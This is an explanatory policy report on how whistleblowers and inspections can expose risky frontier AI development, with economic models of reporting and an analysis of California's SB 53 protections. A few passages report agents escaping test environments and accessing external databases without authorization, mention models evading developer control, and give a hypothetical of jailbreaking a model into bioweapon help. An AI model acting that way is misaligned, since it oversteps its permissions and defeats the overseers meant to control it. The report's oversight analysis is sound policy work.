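# Whistleblowers and Inspections as Ways to Detect Risky AI Development

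## Why outsiders cannot easily see risky AI development

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They do much of their riskiest work on their own computers, in view of their own staff, before the public can use the result, so governments and outside researchers mostly know what the companies tell them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It recommended protecting whistleblowers and giving legal cover to outside evaluators so that outsiders can learn more than developers disclose.

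A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. A tip is a single unchecked report of this kind. An inspection is an examination by outsiders. Whistleblowers and inspections can reveal what a company's managers would prefer to keep quiet, though both can miss it.

### From the start of training to release

A developer first trains a model on a large amount of text and other data, which can take months. It then usually trains the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Staff save intermediate versions throughout training and can test or use any of them. Internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, often begins well before release, and some models are never released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal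 Deployments?* (2026) describes developers' growing reliance on internally deployed models for engineering and AI research, which means a flawed model can help build its successor.

Companies take different precautions at different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests whether a model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, it also guards against misuse by customers. Outsiders can see only the last stage well. Once a model is public, users find faults and complain, and companies often respond with improvements. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment produces no such signals.

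Five kinds of dangerous fact can arise in the hidden stages.

An unreleased model may have a capability that nobody outside the company knows about. On August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra had reached it. A model at that level, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Outsiders could not test Astra because it was unreleased, and they learned of the ability because OpenAI published it.

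A team may skip a safety test. Developers' safety policies commonly specify when tests must happen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists as examples before deployment, during training and after deployment. Tests during training matter more as models grow more capable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

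Weak security could let a thief copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An agent, a model that carries out long tasks by using software tools, may get out of its test environment and into other people's systems. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have already accessed external databases without authorization.

Finally, the company may break a safety commitment. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to applying safeguards during development to any model that reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require. Senior leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If leadership overruled the group on an unreleased model, the people involved might be the only ones who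 knew.

Public records of AI failures do not give outsiders a clear view of risky development. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, all of tangible harm from deployed systems. The database did not track near misses or anticipated risks. Almost all the information the paper says governments need originates inside companies, including current and upcoming training runs, the results of safety tests, signs of dangerous abilities, and occasions when a company's review procedures failed or went unused.

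### What is unlawful and what is only dangerous

Few of these things are illegal in themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is the model for similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Singer and colleagues explain that under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get powers to verify their claims. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, so skipping a test promised in the framework breaks California law, but skipping one the company never promised may be legal, even if it is reckless. The same applies to weak security. The European Union's AI Act directly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, secure them adequately and report serious incidents.

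Neither law forbids a company to train a model with a dangerous ability, but the company breaks the law if it omits the ability from a required report or makes a false statement about it. The escaped agent is a harder case. A person who broke into another firm's database could go to prison, but computer-crime statutes generally require intent, and a developer whose test went wrong did not intend a break-in. The company may have to report a grave incident, but it may not have to tell anyone about a small one.

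Two commitments that look equally serious to an engineer can have quite different legal weight, so the significance of breaking one depends on which document contains it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company's practices match Californian and European requirements. The company's older Preparedness Framework also contains practices that, by its own account, go beyond current law.

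Risky AI development can be lawful, which limits both whistleblowing and inspections. An insider who reports a lawful danger may fall outside whistleblower laws written for reports of illegal acts. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recommended additional protections and rewards for whistleblowers because the risks are new and a list of illegal acts may not cover them. An inspector who works from a checklist of legal duties can miss these dangers too. Here, "violation" means any breach of a written rule, whether in a statute or in a company's own safety policy. Dangerous development that breaks no such rule is harder for anyone to pursue.

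### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes three ways an authority that depends on specialists can get information. It can watch the specialists directly, which takes a great deal of time and effort. It can ask them to report on themselves, but they may withhold damaging information. Or it can listen to a knowledgeable third party, who may have their own reasons to mislead. The paper is about legislators and government agencies, but the list applies reasonably well to AI companies. If a company's own reports are not sufficient, an authority can still watch the company directly or listen to third parties.

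Under a tip-led regime, an agency waits for insiders to report problems, then investigates. Under an inspection-led regime, the agency sends inspectors whether or not anyone has complained. The visits may be short, or outside evaluators may work inside the company for weeks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both among seven ways to monitor AI projects, along with others such as mandatory reporting and espionage.

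Political scientists drew this contrast decades ago. McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) disputed the claim that the United States Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies. Scholars who made that claim had been looking for "police patrols", in which legislators search for violations on their own initiative by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. Congress did little of this and instead set up "fire alarms", which are rules that give citizens and interest groups access to information and standing in court so that they can watch the agencies and raise the alarm themselves.

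Their explanation assumes that legislators want to be re-elected, and so want credit for solving problems and no blame for causing them. A legislator on patrol spends most of the time on agency decisions that no voter objects to. A patrol can also examine only a small sample of decisions, so it will miss some that voters strongly object to. With a fire alarm, the people who have suffered bring the case to the legislator, who earns their gratitude by fixing it and has done little of the work of finding it. Statutes are also often vague, and it may be hard to recognise a violation until someone complains of one. Magazinnik concludes in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a university lecture course, that Congress has no reason to neglect monitoring, because it becomes advantageous and takes almost no effort.

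The 1984 argument explains why legislators prefer alarms to patrols, but it does not establish that alarms find more violations, and two of its steps are weak when applied to frontier AI. First, the people who raise alarms in that argument are mostly those whom an agency has harmed, so they have good reason to complain. An unreleased AI model has usually not yet harmed anyone outside the company, so only employees can raise the alarm. They depend on the company for their pay, and they have to do the searching that legislators avoid. Second, waiting for complaints makes most sense when the authority can repair the damage afterwards, but it cannot recover a stolen model.

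*Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC* (Raustiala, 2004) offers a better argument for alarms. Raustiala studied a North American environmental agreement that lets any resident or campaign group allege that a government is failing to enforce its own environmental law. He argued that this procedure works better than patrols alone because it draws on what individuals privately know. It had brought in 43 submissions since 1995, nine of which had led to a completed official "factual record". His example of a patrol is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a central authority carries out inspections. Raustiala also notes that the distinction between patrols and alarms concerns where information comes from, not how severely anyone acts on it, and that many institutions mix the two.

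### Four measures

Coverage is the range of violations that a regime can detect. A tip requires an insider who knows the fact, recognises it as wrong and is willing to report it. Tips suit decisions made in conversation, such as an instruction to postpone a test until after a launch. Inspectors depend on access, skill and traces, such as a missing test result or an account that can copy model weights without approval. They can also find weaknesses that no employee has noticed and so none could report.

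Detection delay is the time from the start of a violation to its discovery by someone able to stop it. If a junior engineer spots the problem on the second day but nobody with authority hears of it for two months, the delay is about two months. The violation window is the time during which the violation exists and could be found. A regime whose detection delay is usually longer than this window may still punish violations, but it will seldom prevent them.

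A false alarm is a report or finding of a violation where there was none. An employee who sees only part of a project may not know that another team ran the tests, and some complainants have grudges. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews several models in which the person raising the alarm is biased. In one, clients of a public agency complain when it wrongly refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when it wrongly grants one. In another, an appeals judge with extreme views dissents so often that the Supreme Court stops paying attention. The paper's own model concerns elections, and in it an alarm is useful only if voters can check it with almost no effort. Checking a claim about an AI training run may require access to the company's records, which is a reason to have inspectors even where tips uncover most violations. Inspectors also raise false alarms,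 for instance when they mistake missing paperwork for a missing test.

Whistleblowers and inspections can deter violations by making discovery likely. A manager who weighs only gains and losses will break a rule only if the gain is larger than the probability of detection multiplied by the cost of being caught. If skipping a test is worth $10 million and exposure would cost $50 million, the expected cost exceeds the gain once the probability of detection is above 20 percent. Deterrence may be the largest benefit of either system, but it is the hardest to measure, since a year without findings could mean good conduct or good concealment. It can also backfire, because managers who fear tips can tell fewer people what they are doing, which makes detection less likely.

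### A two-month training run

Suppose a lab has publicly promised to test each model for dangerous cyber abilities before reinforcement learning begins and every two weeks during it. A rival is about to release a better model. The lab runs the training from March 1 to April 30 without doing any of the tests, although the model is becoming good at breaking into computer systems. Thirty people work on the run, and perhaps five of them know about the tests.

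Under a tip-led regime, the agency does nothing until one of the five speaks up. An engineer might notice the missing results in the second week and ask her manager, who assures her that the tests are coming. At the end of the fifth week she writes to the agency, which needs two weeks to check her account. The detection delay is seven weeks, and the agency can still stop the last week and a half of the run. Much of this outcome depends on luck. The agency would have learned nothing if she had assumed that another team was doing the tests. If the lab had made its promise only in an internal memo, the agency might have had no power to act on her tip, and she might have had no legal protection for sending it.

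Under an inspection-led regime, the agency does not need a whistleblower. If it visits once a year on a date the lab cannot predict, it has about a one-in-six chance of visiting during the run, and the inspectors must then think to ask for that run's test records. If the lab has known since January that they are coming on June 1, they arrive a month after the run ended and three months after the violation began. They may well find the gap in the records, and the lab may be penalized, but its staff will already have been using the model for weeks.

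## How an insider's report comes about and where it fails

Before an authority can act on a tip, an insider has to see the relevant fact, recognise that it is dangerous, decide to report it and choose a recipient with the power to act. The recipient then has to believe the report and investigate. A failure at any of these six steps leaves the danger in place, so the process can be unreliable even if each step is fairly reliable. If each step succeeded 80 percent of the time, only about 26 percent of dangerous facts would lead to an investigation (0.8^6).

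### Seeing the fact and understanding it

Frontier developers divide their work among teams. The engineer who runs a training job may never see the safety results, and the person who tests a model may not know which version the company later used. Companies also have a legitimate reason to restrict information, because anyone who knows a secret could leak it to a competitor.

An insider who does see the fact may not be able to tell whether it signals a problem. A bookkeeper who finds two sets of accounts can be fairly sure that something is wrong, but the evidence at an AI company may be a somewhat higher score on a hacking test, measured against a safety threshold whose wording is open to dispute. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, point out that an employee may struggle to tell whether a system is high-risk before anyone has used it.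 They suggest that a government whistleblower office include a body that advises people on whether they have reasonable cause for concern.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a private nonprofit, already runs a similar service that lets insiders put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the service, and AIWI is Koch's own organisation.

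### Deciding to report

Employees of frontier developers have a lot to lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57 percent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. Many employees are also not US citizens and could lose their visas along with their jobs.

Whistleblowers may also find it hard to get another job. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as tight-knit, so someone who reports one developer may well meet friends of former colleagues when applying to another.

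Secrecy agreements add a legal threat. The Information reports that OpenAI came under criticism in May 2024 for requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep equity they had already earned. OpenAI has since dropped the policy. Such an agreement can keep people quiet even if a court would refuse to enforce it, because an employee may need a lawyer to find that out.

### The chance of at least one report

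Suppose that n insiders know a dangerous fact and that each reports it with probability q, whatever the others do. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each informed insider independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting a problem, the chance of at least one report is about 64 percent with fifty insiders and about 10 percent with five. To match the fifty, each of the five would need about an 18 percent chance of reporting. A company that tells fewer people about a problem therefore makes a report much less likely, whether or not it means to.

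The formula assumes that insiders decide independently, but they work under the same managers, hold shares in the same company and have signed the same agreements. If half of all companies treat critics so harshly that nobody reports, and q is 4 percent at the rest, the average is still 2 percent, but the chance of a report from fifty insiders falls from 64 percent to about 44 percent. With five insiders it barely changes, from 10 percent to 9 percent. Shared incentives therefore lower the chance of a report most in large groups, where the formula puts that chance highest.

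Insiders may also wait for one another. Each may want somebody to report the danger but prefer not to be the one who does it, a situation that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Say that every insider gains U if at least one person reports, and that anyone who reports pays a personal cost K, which is smaller than U. An insider is indifferent between reporting and waiting when K equals U multiplied by the chance that nobody else will report. If all of them reason this way and report with the same probability, the chance of at least one report is

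1 − (K/U)^(n/(n − 1))

In this model, extra witnesses make a report less likely. When K is half of U, the chance of a report is 75 percent with two insiders, 58 percent with five and 51 percent with fifty. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020), which applies the game to people leaving a building, also finds that the chance approaches a fixed limit as the group grows.

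According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm the theory's prediction that each person is less likely to volunteer in a larger group, but they typically do not confirm its prediction that the larger group as a whole is less likely to produce a volunteer.

*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which adding a second potential whistleblower could make a report less likely. One player divided a pot of money among others, only some of whom knew how large it was. When the pot was small, these insiders had a selfish reason to reveal its size, because outsiders might otherwise reject a low offer as unfair. When it was large, only altruism could explain speaking up. Close to 60 percent of insiders spoke up when nobody else could. When a second insider could also do so and altruism was the only motive,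 the share fell to 20 percent. If two insiders each speak up 20 percent of the time, at least one does so only 36 percent of the time. The experiment found no such drop when insiders had a selfish reason to speak.

Laboratory stakes are small, and no participant risks a career. Still, the experiment suggests that conscience may motivate insiders less when they know others could act, so the motives of real whistleblowers matter.

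### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they filled in 58 fields using interviews, news reports and academic work. They gave a range or a minimum where some cases were unclear from the sources.

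| What Beri and Baker found | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault | at least 90% |
| Had moral motives, at least in part | at least 87% |
| Had a grudge as a motive | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Made the first tip within a year of discovery | at least 67% |
| Sent the first tip outside the organisation | 50% |
| Sent the last tip outside the organisation | at least 83% |
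| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

The most common forms of retaliation were harassment and unjust dismissal, and four people received death threats. Reporting helped the careers of 17 to 30 percent of the whistleblowers. In 80 percent of cases the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event. In the 19 ongoing cases with a known end, the wrongdoing lasted a median of about three years. The mean was about seven years, partly because two cases lasted 26 and 38 years.

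These figures describe people whose reports succeeded and became famous. The lists leave out employees who saw the same things and kept quiet, as well as most of those who reported and got nowhere, so the sample cannot provide a value for q. The 87 percent figure also does not show that conscience makes people report, since colleagues who stayed silent may have had consciences too. Beri and Baker tried to reduce this problem by recording what they could about those colleagues, but the information was sparse. The sample also includes few people who knew only a small part of what was happening, as at least 90 percent of the whistleblowers understood the general scope of the wrongdoing.

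As Beri and Baker acknowledge, focusing on famous cases probably lowers the share of whistleblowers who sought anonymity, because a named person makes a better news story. AIWI, which tracks AI insiders who raise concerns, has documented 16 anonymous cases and 6 named ones. The retaliation figure could be too high, because a dismissal makes a case more newsworthy and those who stayed anonymous may have escaped retaliation. It could also be too low, because employees who expected the worst retaliation may never have reported.

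Selection probably also inflates the three-year median. If the chance of a report is small and roughly the same every month, a violation lasting six years is up to 36 times as likely to be reported as one lasting two months. A list of famous reports will therefore contain too many long violations.

Even so, the figures for delay are discouraging for AI. A first tip within a year of discovery may come soon enough to stop a fraud that lasts several years, but it could easily come too late to catch a two-month training run. The year also begins when the whistleblower discovers the wrongdoing, which may be long after it started.

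### How large a reward should be

Paying whistleblowers can make up for what they lose. Givati (2018), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, modelled an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who may report it. The smallest reward that deters the employer satisfies

z_t · w(z_t R, C) − z_f · w(z_f R, C) = g/s

Here g is the employer's gain from the violation, s is the sanction, R is the reward, and C is the employee's personal cost of reporting. The function w gives the probability that the employee reports, which rises with the expected reward and falls with the cost. A true report leads to a sanction with probability z_t, and a false one with probability z_f. The left side is the extra risk of punishment that an employer takes on by breaking the law.

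For the skipped test with a $10 million gain and a $50 million penalty, g/s is again 20 percent. If true reports succeed half the time and false ones never do, the chance of a report must reach 40 percent to deter the company. That requires each of fifty independent insiders to report with a probability of about 1 percent, or each of five with a probability of about 10 percent. If an innocent company also runs a 5 percent risk of punishment because of false reports, obeying the law protects it less, and the chance of a true report must reach 50 percent.

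Rewards should rise with the reporter's potential loss because employees with more to lose are less willing to report. In Givati's example, young employees at a start-up may need larger rewards than older employees about to retire from a car manufacturer. Engineers at frontier developers are more like the start-up employees.

Givati also concludes that minor violations may need proportionally larger rewards than serious ones, since the law often punishes them lightly relative to the gain. The same problem arises if an AI company can gain far more from a violation than it would pay in fines. Once the gain exceeds the sanction, no reward can deter the company, because it would still benefit from the violation even if punishment were certain.

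Givati's earlier paper, *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), found in a theoretical model that the best reward does not keep rising with the reporter's loss. When that loss is very high, the best reward is zero, because society does better to tolerate the violation than to induce a report that harms the reporter so much. This makes sense only if the violation does less harm than the report, which is hard to believe of an AI model that has been stolen or has escaped its test environment.

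A reward must also stay below the sanction, or the company and the whistleblower could profit by working together. If the sanction were $50 million and the reward $60 million, a company could break the rule, have an employee report it, pay the sanction and split the remaining $10 million with the employee. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) avoids this by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects.

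On a $50 million sanction, that would be $5 million to $15 million, or many years of an engineer's equity. On a $1 million sanction, it would be at most $300,000, or about one year of equity, and the employee would also have to consider the chance that the report fails. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI unless the sanctions are large enough. Raising the percentage would not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no sanction to share.

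Some critics worry that paying whistleblowers crowds out moral motives. Beri and Baker found that experiments on this conflict. They also cite a study of 26 people who reported pharmaceutical companies under a law that gives successful claimants a share of the money recovered. These whistleblowers said their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. People may flatter themselves when they explain their own conduct, but the study suggests that moral motives can survive the offer of a reward. The experiment by Choo and colleagues also supports paying whistleblowers, since altruism was the motive that weakened when somebody else could speak up.

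Rewards can do harm in other ways. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which a manager who finds a defect must decide whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. If the reward is too large, the manager expects a report and tells nobody, so a larger reward can raise q but lower n, the number of people who know. Large rewards for reporting outside the company can also discourage employees from raising problems internally. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018) explains that an employee who persuades the company not to commit a crime loses the chance of a reward for reporting it.

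False reports are a more familiar objection. Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino write in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that false reports have not been a major problem in several American programmes. They argue that where retaliation is severe, larger rewards should be combined with tougher penalties for false reports.

### Reaching someone who can act

A manager can often act on a report fastest, since they can order a missing test the same day, but they may be the person who decided to skip it. Official internal channels can have a similar conflict of interest. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI's channel ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* describes interviews with current and former insiders, which found that many employees did not know, understand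 or trust their company's reporting system, and that one felt uncomfortable even asking about it.

If an employee goes outside the company to a journalist, the journalist can publicize the danger but cannot demand the company's records or halt a training run. A government agency may have those powers but lack the knowledge to use them. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving reports about AI have technical experts on its staff or readily available.

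### Being believed

A report is easier to believe if colleagues confirm it. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, argues that many reports in Britain's National Health Service fail for want of this support. A colleague who backs a report has to give evidence, which invites questions about the colleague's own conduct. In Ercole's theoretical model, colleagues support a report only if the violation seems more severe than a threshold:

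θ* = [k + φH + (s*/(1 − s*)) · Δ] / B

Here k is the trouble of supporting the report, and φH is the harm that colleagues risk by exposing their own conduct. B is the credit they receive per unit of severity if management accepts the report. If management rejects it, they are worse off by Δ than if they had stayed silent. The threshold s* is the share of colleagues who must support the report before management accepts it. A threshold of half multiplies Δ by one, while a threshold of 80 percent multiplies it by four, so that colleagues will support only reports of much graver violations.

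This formula does not include the whistleblower's punishment. Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal can therefore bring in more reports without making management more likely to accept them. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who give evidence, like the leniency competition authorities offer members of price-fixing cartels. An amnesty could matter at an AI company where the few people who know about a missing test are the ones who should have run it.

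Management sometimes acts against the people who report a problem. Ercole recounts that executives at the Countess of Chester Hospital made consultants who had raised the alarm about deaths of newborn babies enter mediation with the nurse they had reported and apologise to her in writing. The records that managers leave behind can also mislead their successors, who may find only a file marked "unsubstantiated", with no explanation, and trust the next report less.

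Some claims are easier to check at an AI company than at a hospital because computers log much of the work. An investigator with access to the logs can check whether a test took place without relying on colleagues' testimony. The logs are less helpful for establishing whether a manager told staff in conversation to ignore the result.

### Sorting the tips

Even a credible report can get lost among thousands of others. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024 and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 tips and awards totaling more than $60 million to 48 whistleblowers, or about one awarded whistleblower for every 560 tips.

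This ratio makes the tips look worse than they are. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips in fiscal 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before. Without their tips, the ratio for 2025 is about one in 310. The SEC also pays only when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, so a tip that stops a smaller fraud earns nothing. And because an award follows an investigation and a sanction, many of the people the SEC rewarded in 2025 will have sent their tips years earlier.

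The workload is still heavy. Critics cited by Beri and Baker say the SEC has 30 to 50 people sifting tips. At 27,000 tips a year, each would have to handle two to four every working day. An AI office would probably receive fewer, but one tip might take an expert several days to check.

Heyes and Kapur's *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (2008) found that pursuing every tip is generally not an agency's best policy, even when it costs nothing, and that the right policy depends on why people report. According to Givati's *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, the model covers people who want to clear their conscience, benefit society or impose costs on their employer. An agency that always investigates gives employees with a grudge an easy way to hurt the company. But a grudge does not make a tip false, and at least a third of Beri and Baker's successful whistleblowers seem to have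 had one.

Ignoring tips can also deter insiders from reporting. At least 40 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were discouraged by doubt that anyone would act, although all of them eventually reported. Ganz and Koch therefore recommend deadlines for replies and point to European rules, which require an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. If an agency took the full three months, a two-month training run would end before the agency gave feedback, even if the tip arrived on the first day.

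## Legal protection for people who report from inside AI companies

Whistleblower laws rarely stop an employer from dismissing someone, but they let that person sue afterwards for lost pay, damages or their old job. An employee thinking of reporting a danger therefore has to guess whether a court would later agree that the law covered the report. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that American private-sector employees have no general federal protection. Congress has passed separate statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and state laws cover some of the rest.

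Most of the older laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, but much dangerous AI work is lawful. In the Institute's example, safety tests show that a model, after a little "jailbreaking" (prompting that gets around its refusals), will give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway. If the release breaks no law and the company fires a tester for warning the government, she has no claim under California's general whistleblower statute.

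### California's general law

That statute, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, matters more than any other because most people who build frontier models work in the state. It forbids retaliation against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke a federal, state or local law and reports it. The employee can report to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the violation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two large gaps. The statute doesn't protect contractors, whom AI companies often hire to evaluate models and attack them to find faults. It also doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

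The statute is stronger on proof. An employee who sues must show that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps because employers seldom admit to retaliation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. They note that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. Shifting the burden of proof makes this easier, but only for someone whose complaint was a protected report.

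### What SB 53 added

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, widened protection partly by creating new legal duties whose violation employees can report. A large developer must follow its published safety framework and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. According to CalMatters (2025), developers must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they think someone may be about to die or be hurt. Any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken one of these rules can report it under section 1102.5. The Institute for Law & AI notes that employees now have legal protection for the first time when they correct a company's public safety claims, provided they do so to the authorities.

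In the earlier example of a lab that skips its cyber tests during a two-month training run, this change could determine whether the engineer is legally protected. If the lab were a large developer that had promised the tests in its published framework, any employee could report the omission with legal protection. If the promise appeared only in an internal memo, the engineer would have to rely on SB 53's other addition, which protects some reports of dangers that break no law.

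That protection applies to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition could include only a few members of the safety team, or everyone who works on information security, since the theft of model weights can count as such an incident. The Institute expects that a court may have to decide. An engineer who runs training jobs and notices a danger cannot be sure whether she is covered.

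The danger must also be specific and substantial and must result from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
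- the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude the risk of killing 49 people, of killing hundreds in separate accidents, or of any cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however large. In the skipped-test example, the most obvious danger is that criminals will use the model to break into computer systems. An engineer who could point only to the internal memo, and who feared criminals more than the model acting alone, might have no protection.

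Employees need only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof that the catastrophe will happen. But the risks are new and hard to quantify, and the Institute worries that insiders who cannot tell whether they have met the threshold will stay quiet. By comparison, federal law protects a railway worker who reports "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith.

Under California's AI law, covered employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority over the problem. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and tell the board every quarter what was reported and how the company responded. Luskin (2025), in *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and making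 companies post employees' rights in the workplace. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the law also restricts the confidentiality terms that companies can impose.

Anonymity may offer little protection in practice. If five people know about a missing test, a manager can often guess who reported it, and the law does not explicitly bar the company from trying to find out. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she can sue for retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. Someone who reports an honest hunch may therefore have no remedy if her name gets out.

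When people report dangerous but legal conduct to authorities outside the company, those authorities may be unable to do much about it. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Companies send their own incident reports to a different body, California's Office of Emergency Services, which lacks clear powers to make a company change what it is doing.

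The penalties for retaliation are also small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking its other rules, but it left the Labor Code's fine for retaliation at $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, earns that much in less than eleven minutes. The greater deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit, in which a court can award damages or order the company to stop retaliating.

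Bullock and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned the governor's advisers that protecting only reports of company policy breaches would give companies a reason to write weak policies. SB 53 has a milder form of this problem because it relies on published frameworks, so a developer that promises less in its framework reduces what its ordinary employees can safely report.

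### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press compared versions of the bill and found that legislators replaced this language between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before it passed. The final version also dropped third-party audits of whether companies were following their own safety plans. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details, and the legislature withheld records of direct communication with his office.

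Some early supporters were dismayed. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, called the narrower definition concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would do enough damage to qualify. The Public Press concluded that SB 53 gives no protection before harm occurs.

Both criticisms go too far. As the Institute for Law & AI reads the statute, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, and any employee can report a broken rule whether or not it has led to harm. The enacted law also helped whistleblowers by lowering the threshold from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, in an earlier draft, to more than 50. But the critics are right about contractors, and about the many ordinary employees who can no longer report a danger that breaks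 no law. The working group that California's governor appointed recommended protecting both groups.

### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

New York added no protections for AI whistleblowers when it passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It relies on its general whistleblower statute, which covers contractors as well as employees and protects anyone who reasonably believes that an activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Significant harm to a single person can be enough. Illinois law uses nearly the same words but requires only a good-faith belief. Either standard would be easier for the tester in the bioweapon example to meet than California's, because she would not have to estimate a death toll or fit the danger into one of three categories. However, most frontier developers have their headquarters in California.

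The European Union's whistleblower directive covers a wide range of people, including contractors and relatives who might suffer for a report. SB 53's own protections do not extend to family members, which the Institute for Law & AI thinks could discourage whistleblowers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. However, section 1102.5 forbids employers to punish an employee because a relative reported lawbreaking. The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, so in principle it shares section 1102.5's gap in covering conduct that is risky but lawful. The gap is narrower in practice because the AI Act places duties directly on developers, so poor security that might be lawful in California can be a breach in Europe. Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* gives August 2026 as the start of protection for reports under the AI Act.

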